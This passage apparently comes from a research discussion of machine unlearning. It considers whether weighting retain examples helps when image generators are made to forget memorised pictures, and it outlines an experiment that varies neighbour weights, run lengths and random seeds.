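Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that mild weights may not help much. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of sampling training images with uniform sampling and found no significant improvement in 48 comparisons. One scheme favoured images that the model seemed likely to forget, but it sampled the most favoured image only 2.7 times as often as the least favoured. These experiments did not try to make the model forget anything, so the sampling had less damage to prevent than it would in unlearning.

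Very uneven weights amount to choosing examples. *BEND* (2026), a method for making image generators forget memorised pictures, replaces an earlier method's weights with equal ones. The earlier method weighted ten similar retain images but usually put almost all the weight on the nearest one. An improvement from weights like these would be weak evidence that the remaining examples needed different weights.

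### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would keep the retain examples fixed and change only their weights. A developer could take a pool of 10,000 examples, including 200 varied neighbours, and weight the neighbours 1, 4, 16 or 64 times as heavily as the rest in separate runs. The weights should multiply the losses, and each example should appear equally often in every run, so that coverage stays the same. Further runs would remove half or all of the neighbours.

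The developer would test each version with several run lengths, several values of λ, and both full training and adapters of different sizes. They would compare models at the same level of forgetting, using both the neighbours from training and new ones. Detecting a five-point difference in accuracy near 50% takes about 1,600 test questions per model if the comparison ignores which questions each model got right. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much accuracy varies by chance.

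If only the examples matter, the gap between weightings should shrink to seed noise as training lengthens, while removing neighbours should still do damage. If the losses compete, the gap should persist in long runs, and the damage to the training neighbours should stay above zero. The developer should also record the gap at normal run lengths, because weights can be worth setting for a three-epoch run even if their effect would vanish after 100 epochs.
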